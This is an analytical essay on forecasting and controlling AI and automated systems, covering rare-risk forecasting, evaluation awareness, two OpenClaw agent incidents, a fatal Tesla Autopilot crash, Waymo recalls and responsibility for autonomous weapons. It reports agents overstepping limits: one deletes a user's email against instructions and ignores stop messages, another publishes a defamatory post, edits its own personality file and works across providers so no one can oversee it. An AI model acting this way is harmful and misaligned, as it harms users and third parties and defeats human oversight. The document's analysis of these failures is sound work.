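The researchers tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances, mainly with Claude models from 2024. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, they came within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. This is useful for judging whether a risk is negligible but crude for finer estimates, since a true risk of 1% could appear as 0.1% or 10%. Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous than those that are too high because they give a developer false confidence. Across all test sizes, the method's forecasts of the worst request were too low 34% of the time, compared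 with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

The team also forecast misaligned choices. They wrote 100,000 sets of standing instructions, like those a company might use to make a model act as a health assistant, and asked multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 0.05 on average. In the cases a developer would care about most, where no instructions in the small test had yet made the bad choice more likely than not, the error was 0.14, compared with 0.18 for the simpler method. Jones and colleagues warn that a model's multiple-choice answers may not match its behaviour elsewhere, and the Mythos 5 replays later supported this warning.

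The method would not have helped AISI much in July, because Mythos 5's behaviour occurred in one run in five and so was not rare. AISI lacked an earlier test in similar conditions, which no calculation can provide. The method also assumes that test requests and real requests come from the same source and differ only in number, but Jones and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may adapt their requests and customers may use a model in new ways.

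Evaluation awareness can break the same assumption, but only if something in the test reveals that it is a test. A request copied word for word from real use is identical whether a customer or a tester sends it, so the assumption is reasonable for a chatbot that answers single questions. To test an agent this way, the tester also has to imitate the websites, files and people it encounters, and GPT-6 Astra's 89% shows how easily a model can doubt the imitation.

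By 2026 OpenAI was using records of real use to forecast how its models would behave. *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists this method, "deployment simulation", alongside fixed tests, monitoring and deliberate attempts to provoke misconduct. In September the company had applied it to its staff's use of Codex, its coding agent, to forecast misaligned behaviour. Tests based on real work should be harder for a model to recognise as tests, and they are closer to the conditions the developer wants to predict. They cannot represent work that nobody has yet given the model, so a developer who moves an agent from writing code to testing network security would need new evidence before relying on the old forecast.

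## Two personal AI agents in February 2026: a failed stop command and an unreviewed attack

Users face the same difficulty as developers when they move an agent from a trial to real work. In early 2026 many people did this at home with OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a language model to its user's email, files and messaging apps and lets it run commands on a computer. That February, one OpenClaw agent deleted its user's email while she was ordering it to stop. Another published a post attacking a stranger, and its operator said nobody had read the post beforehand.

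### How the inbox deletion happened

Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, had spent weeks using an OpenClaw agent on a "toy" inbox of unimportant email. The agent ran on a Mac mini, and she messaged it from her phone. When she gave it her real inbox, she asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and added "don't action until I tell you to" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

Like the agents in AISI's test, OpenClaw summarizes earlier material during long tasks, a step called compaction. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* explains that compaction keeps a conversation within the model's context window, the limited amount of text it can process at once. Yue's real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and by her account the summary left out her instruction to wait. The agent was already archiving old email from other accounts,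 according to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*. If the summary still included the task, omitting her instruction would have amounted to permission to proceed.

Yue's screenshots show the agent running commands to trash every email older than 15 February that was not on a keep list. At 6:00 pm she asked what it was doing. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03, but the agent kept running commands. She then ran to the Mac mini and shut down the agent's processes.

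Accounts of the damage differ, though all originate with Yue. *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that Kate Crawford, a professor at the University of Southern California, told a trade conference that the agent had deleted the entire inbox. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) describes only an attempt to delete emails. In its message to Yue, the agent said it had trashed or archived hundreds of emails, which fits the commands in the screenshots better than either of the other accounts.

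Compaction cannot explain the whole failure, because Yue sent her stop messages after the deletions had begun. The agent's later replies don't clarify the cause. When she asked whether it remembered being told to wait for approval, it answered, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." That seems to contradict her account of a lost instruction, but her question had just repeated the instruction, and a language model can produce a plausible confession whether or not it is accurate.

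### What control requires

Control does not always require prediction. A thermostat keeps a room at 20°C without a weather forecast, because it measures the temperature and switches the heating on when the room gets too cold and off when it gets too warm. It keeps working through a sudden frost or with a window open. But anyone who relies on it needs to be able to predict that switching the heating off will let the room cool. If an electrician wired the switch the wrong way round, the thermostat would heat a hot room further, however accurately it measured the temperature.

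The correction also has to come in time. If the radiators stayed hot for three hours after the heating went off, the room would overheat every day. And a later correction has to be able to undo the error. Turning the heating back on can warm a cold room, but it can't repair a pipe that burst overnight.

Yue could see what was happening because her phone showed the commands as the agent ran them. She did not need to predict which email it would trash next, only that it would stop when she told it to, and that prediction was wrong.

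OpenClaw did have a stop command. Tom's Hardware reports that readers told Yue the program itself responds to a plain "stop", so the model does not have to understand or obey the message. None of her messages consisted of that word alone. Within days, version 2026.2.24 added "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" to the phrases that halt the agent (OpenClaw, 2026). The release notes do not mention Yue, but two of the new phrases match two of her messages. The program still acted on a phrase only if it was the whole message. A frightened user is unlikely to remember which wording works, so this control also depended on the user behaving predictably.

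The delay made the loss larger. If an agent trashes 100 emails a minute, a stop command that works after one minute limits the loss to 100, but a user who needs six minutes to reach the computer loses 600.

Much of the damage to Yue's email was probably reversible, because archived email stays in the account and Gmail normally keeps trashed messages for 30 days. Other OpenClaw users suffered harm that even a perfect stop button could not have reversed. According to The Daily Star, the software engineer Chris Boyd gave an agent access to his messages, and it sent more than 500 that nobody had asked for. Landymore, in *Meta's Head of AI Safety Just Made a Mistake*, mentions an OpenAI researcher who claims to have lost $450,000 when his agent gave its cryptocurrency to a stranger who begged for money.

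### Limits outside the model

Yue's instruction to wait was text, so it could work only while it remained in the context window and only if the model followed it. A permission or a switch outside the model does not depend on either condition.

| Safeguard | What could defeat it | Likely effect in Yue's case |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the chat | Compaction drops it, or the model does not follow it | Failed |
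| Rule in the agent's memory file | The model does not follow it | Would have survived compaction |
| Fixed stop phrase | The user words it differently | Should have worked if she had sent the exact phrase |
| Approval prompt before each command | The user approves without reading | Would have held back the first deletion |
| Read-only access to the inbox | The user sets it up wrongly | Would have made deletion impossible |
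| Shutting down the processes | The user is away from the computer | Worked, but only after hundreds of emails |

After the deletions, the agent wrote a rule into its memory file to show a plan and get approval before acting. According to Tom's Hardware, the contents of this file effectively survive compaction. But the rule is still an instruction, and instructions can fail even when they are in the model's context. In AISI's replays of the Mythos 5 attack, a direct ban sometimes failed.

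Users could instead have the program enforce approval. According to OpenClaw's May 2026 documentation, the agent in a normal single-user setup can run commands on the host computer without asking, a default the developers call intentional. By July, OpenClaw listed settings that block all commands, allow only those on a list, or ask for approval. The agent's requests could tighten the approval rule but not loosen it.

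Approval prompts can fail too, because a user who has to approve hundreds of commands will probably stop reading them. Read-only access would have suited Yue better, since she wanted suggestions, and an agent can suggest which emails to delete without being able to delete them. She could then have reviewed the list and given the agent permission to trash only the emails she approved.

More people now face this choice. Engadget's *Claude can help manage your email inbox* reports that Anthropic's assistant can write and send email without approval if the user allows it.

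### Why weeks of success were weak evidence

When asked whether she had been testing the agent's limits on purpose, Yue said she had made a "rookie mistake" and become overconfident after the agent gained her trust with weeks of good results on the toy inbox.

*Trust in Automation* (2004), an influential review by John Lee and Katrina See, helps explain the mistake. It describes three kinds of information on which people base their trust in a machine: how well it has performed, how it works, and what its designers built it to do. Yue based her trust mainly on how well the agent had performed. Knowing how it worked would have served her better here, because someone who had compaction in mind could have predicted trouble in a large inbox without having seen the agent fail.

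Lee and See also distinguish trust in a machine as a whole from trust in it for certain functions or situations. Yue had grounds to trust the agent with a small inbox, but extended that trust to a much larger one.

A month of daily runs without a failure would have shown only that the failure rate on the toy inbox was probably below about 10%. More runs would have lowered that figure, but they could not have revealed a fault that appears only in a large inbox. If the context window holds 150,000 words and an average email has 300, a toy inbox of 50 emails takes up a tenth of the window, so compaction may never happen. A real inbox of 5,000 emails would fill the window ten times over. Consistency measures based on repeating a task under unchanged conditions would also miss such a fault. A single trial on a full-sized copy of the real inbox would have been more informative than another month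 of successful runs on the toy one.

Yue's profession made the story famous, but expertise protects people less than they might expect. *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey's review of research on how people monitor automated systems, found that both beginners and experts become complacent, especially when other tasks also need their attention, and that simple practice does not eliminate the problem.

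Trust also differs from reliance. Lee and See treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour that trust influences but does not determine. A person may rely on a machine they distrust because they have no alternative or don't much care what happens. Philosophers often add a moral difference. Annette Baier argued in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) that people can feel betrayed by someone they trusted, but only disappointed by something they merely relied on. The agent told Yue "I'm sorry" and promised that it would not happen again, which had the form of an apology for betrayal. But an agent loses nothing by breaking a promise, so the promise gave her no reason to depend on the agent beyond the new rule in its memory file.

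### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

Earlier that month, an OpenClaw agent using the name MJ Rathbun offered a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a widely used software library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it. The agent replied with a link to a blog post it had published accusing him of prejudice, as Willison reported at the time.

The project requires a human to be involved in new contributions, and Shambaugh had reserved this task for beginners. He had spent longer describing and measuring the improvement than it would have taken him to make it, because he wanted a new programmer to learn from it. The maintainers later decided that the improvement was not worth having.

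The post was about 1,100 words long and persuaded many people. Shambaugh estimates in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that about a quarter of the comments he saw took the agent's side, usually where people had followed a link straight to its blog. The agent later published an apology but left the attack online.

Nobody claimed the agent for days. Its operator then came forward anonymously, and Shambaugh posted the operator's account. The operator had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software, schedule its own work, and blog often about what it was doing. When it told them about comments on its work, they usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". They said they had not ordered the attack or read it before the agent published it. When the agent reported the angry reaction, they told it to "act more professional".

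The operator also used the blog to monitor the agent, because reading it saved them from getting messages. They would therefore learn what the agent had written about someone only after it was public.

The agent's personality came from a text file that included the description "scientific programming God" and instructions to have strong opinions and not to stand down. The file's one real rule ended with "Everything else is fair game." Shambaugh points out that the file contains none of the elaborate tricks people use to get around a model's safety training. The agent could edit the file, and the operator could not say when the lines about not standing down and championing free speech had appeared or changed. The operator suspected that the agent had picked up some of its personality on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

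The operator switched between models from several companies, so each company could see only the requests sent to its own model, and none could see everything the agent did. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* presents this as deliberate. One company might have seen the agent researching Shambaugh and another might have seen it editing code, but neither could have connected the two.

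The operator did not trust the agent with their own files. They ran it on an isolated virtual machine with separate accounts so that it could not leak their personal data. But they let it post publicly without review, so the people it might write about had no similar protection.

### What rests on the operator's word

We know about the instructions, the lack of review and the switching between providers from the operator's account. The operator's published denial reads "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", but the surrounding sentences suggest a missing "not". The agent posted a matching copy of most of the personality file, but this is weak confirmation because the operator could also post to the agent's blog.

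Records from GitHub, the site where programmers share code, provide some independent evidence. Shambaugh found that the agent had worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and published the attack eight hours into that stretch. This pattern is good evidence that a machine was doing the work, but it doesn't rule out that a human ordered the attack, because the operator could have messaged the agent at any point.

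Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a person was pretending to be an agent. These are the estimates of one well-informed person, who was also the victim. Before the operator came forward, 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* said that nobody could tell from the available information whether an agent had acted alone.

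If the operator ordered the attack, the case has little to do with unpredictability, and the agent was a convenient way to defame someone. If they did not, they still left the agent running for six days after the post appeared, and they have not explained why. Shambaugh suspects they wanted to see how the experiment would turn out. Yue tried and failed to stop her agent from her phone, whereas this operator could apparently have stopped theirs on the first day.

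### Whether both were ordinary negligence

Many readers blamed both incidents entirely on careless operators. On this view, the agents' unpredictability excuses no one, because it is a reason to take more care. Dania Durnas, a security writer whom Shambaugh quotes, goes further and advises people not to use OpenClaw at all, since it is "only useful when it's dangerous". That is too sweeping, because an agent with read-only access could still have done most of what Yue wanted.

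The charge of carelessness against Yue is fairly strong. OpenClaw's documentation described compaction, users had reported losing days of context to it, and the program's creator, Peter Steinberger, had warned that it was unfinished. This kind of failure was foreseeable, even if nobody could have predicted which emails would be lost. But the developers could have foreseen it too. Crawford responded that if Meta's head of safety has problems with such an agent, everyone should ask how rigorously developers test these systems. A developer who knows that experts make a mistake should expect ordinary users to make it too, and can choose safer default settings.

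The attack in the Shambaugh case was harder to foresee. Shambaugh calls it the first of its kind, and another writer he quotes describes the personality file as "very tame". Few people reading that file beforehand would have predicted an attack on a named volunteer. Shambaugh still thinks the attack was a predictable result of "negligence / apathy", if the operator wrote the file much as published.

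The case for negligence requires less foresight than that. Anyone who lets a language model publish under its own account can expect it to eventually write something false or unfair about somebody. Precaution would also have taken little effort. The operator could have had the agent save its posts as drafts, at least when they named a person, and reading 1,100 words takes about five minutes.

In a later comment, the agent asked what an operator can do to an autonomous agent besides adding a note to its instructions. The operator could have taken away its blog or switched it off, so "the agent did it" is a poor excuse. California's AB 316 bars defendants from using an AI system's autonomy as a defence. Crawford calls it "accountability laundering" when companies blame an algorithm. The operator came close to this by writing that they did not know why the agent had decided to attack, and they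 made their apology conditional on the experiment having harmed Shambaugh. Yue, who had mainly harmed herself, admitted the mistake under her own name.

In each case a person could have prevented the harm with modest care, so neither is a responsibility gap in Matthias's sense. But Shambaugh did not know who that person was in his case. He contrasts the agent with the news site Ars Technica, whose reporter used AI while covering the story and published quotations that Shambaugh had never written. The site withdrew the article, the reporter apologised, and readers knew whom to hold responsible. The agent's operator remained anonymous even after coming forward, so Shambaugh could ask them to shut the agent down but could not easily hold them accountable for the attack.

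Shambaugh wants rules that require AI agents to be identifiable and traceable to their owners, and that make operators liable. Online platforms would have to enforce these rules. He doubts that AI companies' own safeguards will be enough, because people can run open models on their own computers. A platform such as GitHub could still require a verified contact for every agent's account. Shambaugh would then have had someone to write to on the day the post appeared, although the requirement would not have prevented the post.

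## Tesla Autopilot outside its intended roads: operating conditions and the human fallback

Summer Yue's agent handled a small inbox for weeks but failed on a large one. Automated vehicle companies try to avoid this kind of failure by deciding in advance where a system may run and testing it there. In 2019, a driver in Florida used Tesla's Autopilot on a type of road that the car's manual excluded, and the car crashed, killing a young woman.

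### Setting limits on where a system runs

An automated vehicle's operating conditions, which engineers call its "operational design domain", are the circumstances its makers designed it for. They usually include road type, speed, weather and time of day. When Mercedes-Benz introduced Drive Pilot in the United States, for example, the system worked only on mapped freeways, in heavy traffic at up to 40 mph, in daylight and clear weather.

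Narrow operating conditions make a system more predictable because testers can cover each situation more thoroughly. Suppose ten features of a journey matter and each has two possible values, such as day or night. That gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, so 10,000 test drives spread evenly would cover each one about ten times. If the company allows only one value for six of the features, 16 combinations remain and each gets 625 drives. If no failures occur in a combination, the upper limit on its failure rate, at 95% confidence, is about 26% after ten drives and about 0.5% after 625. The validity envelope in the Predictable AI proposal is a more formal version of the same idea.

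Makers also have to plan for conditions changing during a journey to ones the car wasn't designed for, such as when rain starts. The car can alert a person to take over, or it can stop by itself. Drive Pilot gave the driver ten seconds to respond and stopped the car if the driver didn't.

If a company only states in the manual that a system is for highways, the decision is left to the driver. The company can enforce the limit with a geofence, which is software that checks the car's position against a map and prevents the system from starting anywhere else. Limits on road type are easy to enforce this way. A limit on flooded roads is harder to enforce because the car has to detect the water first.

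### The crash on Card Sound Road

According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S with Autopilot on, a few miles from his home in Key Largo, on 25 April 2019. Autopilot kept the car in its lane and controlled its speed. It was a Level 2 system on the industry's scale, which means the driver must watch the road and be ready to act at all times.

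McGee dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign at a T-junction at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The Tahoe struck two people, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo.

Card Sound Road is a rural, mostly unlit two-lane road where people often walk and vehicles often stop at the side. The owner's manual described Autosteer, Autopilot's steering feature, as "intended for use only on highways and limited-access roads", but Tesla still let drivers switch it on there. Autopilot capped the car's speed at 45 mph away from highways, so the software could evidently distinguish highways from other roads.

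McGee had overridden that cap by pressing the accelerator. About 66 seconds before the crash, the dashboard warned him that the cruise control would not brake while he did so. The car kept steering. It detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but it gave no audible warning and did not brake. The two sides disagreed about whether pressing the accelerator had disabled the automatic emergency brake.

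Autopilot shut off 1.65 seconds before impact, with a visual alert. At 62 mph, a car covers about 150 feet in that time. A driver who needed 1.5 seconds to look up and reach the brake would have travelled 136 of those feet before braking.

Tesla had good reason to expect crashes of this kind, though nobody could have predicted this particular one. After a fatal Autopilot crash in 2016, the National Transportation Safety Board recommended that carmakers restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for, and Tesla did not respond. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said of drivers in 2018 that "they just get too used to it", according to The Daily Beast. In a German survey that Tesla commissioned, 47 of 675 drivers, or 7%, thought the car could drive itself.

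Tesla also had records of McGee's own behaviour. In three months he had received 23 "strikeouts", which Autopilot imposes on inattentive drivers. He would often pull over, shift into Park and back into Drive, and carry on with Autopilot. On his last journey he had already received one strikeout and was one chime away from a second.

### Tesla's defence and the verdict

Tesla said in a statement quoted by Fortune (2025) that the crash "had nothing to do with Tesla's Autopilot technology" and blamed a distracted driver. McGee's words supported much of this. He told the emergency operator "I wasn't looking", and he accepted that watching the road was his job even with Autopilot on.

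Judge Beth Bloom let the case go to trial anyway. *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash* (Stempel, 2025) reports that she reasoned McGee's admitted fault did not automatically make him solely responsible, particularly as he had expected Autopilot to avoid the collision. She also thought a driver might struggle to learn the risks from a manual on the car's touchscreen.

The victims' side argued that the car lacked three safeguards. Tesla (2025) attacked all three when it asked the judge to overturn the verdict.

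| Missing safeguard | How it might have helped | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Geofence | Autopilot would not have been steering on Card Sound Road | McGee could still have reached for his phone and pressed the accelerator |
| Camera watching the driver | It could have detected that he was looking down | He had already ignored or worked around many warnings |
| Braking for obstacles outside the lane | The car might have slowed before it hit the Tahoe | Tesla says no car in 2019 could do this |

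Causation was the weakest part of the case against Tesla. The victims' experts conceded that McGee might have been distracted without Autopilot, and other drivers have run the same stop sign without it. But one of the experts, Mary Cummings, testified that changes Tesla made to monitoring in a later recall would "probably" have suspended McGee from Autopilot that day.

Tesla argued correctly that no comparable car in 2019 had all three of these features, but General Motors' Super Cruise, on sale since 2017, already worked only on mapped highways and used a camera to check that the driver was watching the road.

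In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee 67%. Reuters (2025) reports that the jurors set compensation at $129 million, with Tesla's share about $42.6 million. The victims had sued McGee separately and settled, so he was not a defendant and pays nothing under this verdict. The jury also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, more than four-fifths of the $243 million it owes.

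The jurors put two-thirds of the blame on the driver and rejected only the claim that he deserved all of it. Sunayana Rane, who studies AI and law, overstates this in *The Foreseeability Paradox* by writing that the jury found Tesla's "blame-shifting" unconvincing.

Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Tesla appealed. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the appeals court to throw out the judgment, or at least to cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation. Based on Tesla's share of the compensation, that would be about $128 million. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which supports Tesla, lists the appeal as pending.

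The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) argues that the verdict will deter companies from inventing safety features, because a company that offers one may have to pay damages for leaving out others. It adds that a car that brakes for objects outside its lane may brake unnecessarily and be hit from behind. That safeguard does carry this risk, but a geofence does not. Tesla could have enforced the limit in its own manual with technology that other carmakers already had.

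A geofence would not have prevented every Autopilot crash. In 2023, a Model S on Autopilot hit a parked fire truck at about 70 mph on an interstate, the type of road Autosteer was meant for. The crash killed the Model S driver, Genesis Mendoza Martinez. *Tesla settles fatal Autopilot fire truck lawsuit, avoiding jury trial* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla settled his family's case on confidential terms. The judge had been willing to let a jury decide whether the name "Autopilot" and Musk's public claims had misled Mendoza Martinez.

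### Why a person is a weak fallback

Tesla's design relied on the driver to notice when Autopilot was about to fail. Parasuraman and Manzey's review found that people grow complacent when they monitor machines. A more reliable machine also gives them less practice at stepping in. Having to correct the car every ten miles keeps a driver alert, but if the car needs correcting only once in 10,000 miles, the driver may go months without having to act.

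Drivers may also fail to intervene when they are watching the road. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), by Victor, Tivesten and colleagues at Volvo, reports test-track experiments with 106 drivers. Each drove a highly reliable automated car for about 30 minutes. The vehicle ahead then moved out of the lane, revealing a stationary car or a garbage bag that the driver had to avoid. In the conditions designed to keep drivers engaged, 21 of 76 drivers (28%) hit the object while looking straight at it, even though reminders had kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. The researchers had also explained the system's limits to some of them.

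Drivers may feel safer on a test track than in traffic, and some may have thought a garbage bag was harmless. Still, the result casts doubt on better monitoring as a fix for the human fallback, because a camera that might have caught McGee looking at the floor would have classed these 21 drivers as attentive.

The US road safety regulator similarly found that Autopilot's warnings did not do enough to keep drivers engaged, while its ease of use and its control over the car encouraged drivers to trust it. It also criticised the name "Autopilot" for suggesting that the driver was not in control.

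After such a failure, the nearest human often takes the blame despite having had little control over the automated system. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone" in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). The term comes from a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The person who takes the blame protects the system's reputation in a similar way. Elish's examples include the pilots of Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and left them to fly a plane they did not understand.

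McGee fits this description only partly. He had far more control than Elish's idea assumes, because he was pressing the accelerator himself and had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, or about 11 seconds at his speed. But Tesla argued that he was the sole cause, which would have held him fully responsible even though the company knew how he used Autopilot and could have restricted it.

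### Making the company responsible for the driving

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 assigns these duties differently. Each car that the government authorises as self-driving must have a company responsible for how it drives. The person in the driver's seat becomes a "user-in-charge", who is immune from prosecution for how the car drives itself but must still be fit to drive and take over when the car signals. The car must give enough warning and handle the situation safely if nobody responds.

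Under an earlier law, from 2018, the insurer of a self-driving car compensates victims first and can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. Victims therefore do not have to prove that anyone could have foreseen the crash.

These rules would not have protected McGee, because Autopilot needed constant supervision and so could not have qualified as self-driving. The Act deals with such systems mainly by making it an offence to market them in a way that could lead people to think they drive themselves. The government has aimed to put the full scheme into effect in late 2027, so it remains largely untested.

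Some companies have accepted responsibility without such a law. Mercedes-Benz said in 2022 that it would take responsibility for crashes Drive Pilot caused while driving the car. The system's narrow operating conditions probably made that promise affordable. A robotaxi company would find it even harder to blame someone else, since the car has no driver.

### Robotaxi failures on ordinary streets

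Clear responsibility does not prevent failures inside the approved conditions. In December 2025 Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, recalled software that mishandled school buses. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes how some robotaxis stopped for a bus with its red lights flashing or its stop arm out, then drove on too early. School buses are a normal part of city traffic, so limits on roads or weather would not have kept the cars away from them.

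Waymo had updated the software on 17 November and believed that its cars now handled school buses better than human drivers. But the school district in Austin, Texas, reported five more incidents that month after Waymo said it had made updates, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Both could be right, because Waymo was comparing failure rates, and cars that fail less often than human drivers can still fail sometimes. The district wanted the cars kept away from schools when children were arriving and leaving.

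A second recall, in May 2026, covered 3,791 Waymo robotaxis. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes how, on faster roads, they might slow down for a flooded lane without stopping. The problem emerged after an empty robotaxi encountered an impassable flooded road in April. Waymo tightened the system's operating limits while it worked on a permanent fix, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis After Vehicle Drove on a Flooded Road* (2026). Waymo owned every affected car and had applied this temporary remedy to all of them. Tesla, by contrast, did not confine Autopilot to suitable roads even after its own recall.

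CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reports a third recall, which followed robotaxis driving past ramp-closure signs into those zones. Floods and closures are hard to exclude with a map because they can appear overnight. A regulator can still impose a cruder limit, as California's Department of Motor Vehicles did when it barred Waymo's robotaxis from the state's freeways after such incidents, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*.

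### Limits for general-purpose AI

Nobody can list everything that people will ask of a chatbot or an agent, the way a robotaxi company can list the streets its cars may use. If a bank tells its chatbot to discuss only mortgages, the chatbot, or a filter in front of it, has to decide whether a question about dividing a house in a divorce counts. It has to recognise that a question is out of scope before it can decline to answer, just as a car has to recognise a flooded road before it can stop. Terms of use that forbid certain tasks are only documented limits, and users can ignore them as McGee ignored his manual.

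Permissions, such as read-only access to an inbox, carry over better to AI agents because a developer can restrict what an agent does without foreseeing every situation it will meet. An operator could also use ratings like ADeLe's to refuse tasks that are too demanding, though ADeLe's forecasts became less accurate on unfamiliar benchmarks.

Rane would presume that AI should not be used where its decisions could seriously harm people. Developers could rebut that presumption by publishing thorough tests and having outsiders check them, and a model approved for one purpose would need further review before being used for another. Rane puts this burden on developers because they can find out how their systems behave, while ordinary users cannot be expected to guess. The Autopilot case supports this, since Tesla had the crash reports and strikeout records, whereas McGee had a manual.

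One objection to narrow deployment is that it gives up most of what makes general-purpose AI useful. People value an agent partly because they can give it a job that nobody planned for, and reviewing each new use might take longer than the job. Refusing a task also doesn't remove its risks, because a tired or less skilled person may do it instead. McGee bought his car partly for help with a 100-mile drive from Boca Raton to Key Largo, and with a geofence he would have had to steer the unlit final stretch himself. Narrow products can also fail commercially. Mercedes-Benz left Drive Pilot out of its updated S-Class in early 2026, which press reports attributed to low demand and high costs.

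The case for narrow deployment is strongest where a mistake could injure someone or could not be undone. Much office work carries neither risk, and a company can set separate limits for different actions. It might let an agent draft any document but pay only invoices of up to $1,000 from known suppliers. The agent would still be useful for unplanned jobs, and the company would know the most it could lose on a single payment.

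Larger payments would then need a person's approval, which brings back the problem of the human fallback. The company could measure how carefully employees check invoices by occasionally adding a false one to the queue and recording whether they reject it. Airports test baggage screeners similarly, by inserting images of weapons into X-ray scans.

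## Autonomous weapons and the claim that no one can be responsible

After the crash on Card Sound Road, a jury could divide the blame between a driver and a carmaker. Some philosophers argue that a more independent machine could kill people and leave nobody to blame. They have developed this argument furthest for autonomous weapons, which identify, select and attack targets without an operator intervening. A person still launches such a weapon and may decide what kinds of target it attacks, but does not choose the particular tank or soldier.

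### Two arguments for a responsibility gap

Matthias based his responsibility gap on the claim that the makers and operators of learning machines can neither know how the machines will behave nor fully control them. He is right that people cannot predict a machine's exact actions, but blame doesn't require that. A man who lets a savage dog loose in a playground cannot know which child it will bite, and he loses control once he unclips the lead. He is still to blame because he knew what kind of harm to expect, and makers of learning machines often know this too.

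Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied the argument to war. He imagines an aircraft controlled by AI that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who are trying to surrender. Nothing has malfunctioned, because the machine had reasons, such as the cost of guarding prisoners. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime. Sparrow considers who could take the pilot's place:

- The programmer. An autonomous system may make choices that its programmer neither predicted nor encouraged. If the programmer warned the army about this, Sparrow thinks blame would be as unfair as blaming parents for what their adult children do.
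- The commander. Officers answer for shells that go astray, but they chose where to aim. Sparrow thinks blaming them becomes less fair as the weapon makes more of the choice.
- The machine. Blaming it would make sense only if people could punish it, and it cannot suffer.

Sparrow adds the principle from the ethics of war that a war is just only if someone can justly be held responsible for the deaths in it. So if nobody can justly be held responsible for the deaths an autonomous weapon causes, using one is wrong.

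The claim that the machine itself cannot be held responsible is sound for any weapon that armies are likely to have soon. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* considers whether people might have grounds to punish a sophisticated robot, but a missile that compares sensor readings with a stored description of a tank is not that sophisticated.

Sparrow's argument depends most on the claim about the commander, which is much weaker than the others. It requires a weapon so independent that the officer who launched it is not to blame, yet too unlike a person to be blamed itself. Schieman, one of Sparrow's critics, denies that any weapon's independence could excuse the officer. Schieman regards an autonomous weapon as a tool, which deserves neither praise nor blame, and holds that the ordinary morality of war is enough to decide who is at fault when it kills wrongly.

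Sparrow also compares autonomous weapons with child soldiers, whom commanders cannot fully control and who are not fully responsible for what they do. The comparison undermines his argument, because people still blame a commander who sends armed children into a village, even if he couldn't predict what they would do. He wrongs the children, but he is also to blame for what happens to the villagers.

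### Blame for the decision to use the weapon

The simplest reply to both arguments is that a person chooses to use a weapon known to be unpredictable. Suppose tests show that 2% of the vehicles a weapon attacks are civilian. A commander who sends it to make 50 attacks should expect it to hit one civilian vehicle on average, and the chance that it hits at least one is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or 64%. The commander can foresee civilian deaths, though not who will die, and has to justify them.

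If nobody has tested the weapon, the commander has no such figure and is at fault for using it without one. The officers who supplied it untested share the fault.

A harder case is a weapon that careful people tested thoroughly and had good reason to think safe, but that fails in a way no reasonable test would have revealed. Perhaps nobody is to blame. But armies already face such cases, for example when a shell with an undetectable defect lands on a house. In *Artificial Intelligence and Responsibility Gaps*, Peter Königs (2022) asks those who believe in a responsibility gap to explain exactly when it occurs and why it should worry anyone. He argues that Sparrow's principle about just war does not explain why it should.

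Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp go further in *The Risks of Autonomous Machines* (2023). They argue that there are no responsibility gaps, because a harm is either blameless or the indirect fault of designers, manufacturers or regulators. They think people should instead be concerned about a "control gap", where a machine poses more risk than is morally acceptable. This describes the untested weapon better, because it draws attention to the risk before anyone has died.

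The reply leaves a problem in criminal law. The Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, generally requires intent and knowledge for a war crime. A commander who accepted a 2% error rate did not intend to kill civilians, and might not have known that any particular attack would do so. The commander may deserve blame for recklessness and still not be guilty of the crime for which a human pilot would stand trial. Rebecca Crootof's *War Torts* (2016) proposed making states pay for such serious harm without proof that an individual committed a crime. Victims would receive compensation, but this would not satisfy people who think somebody should go to prison.

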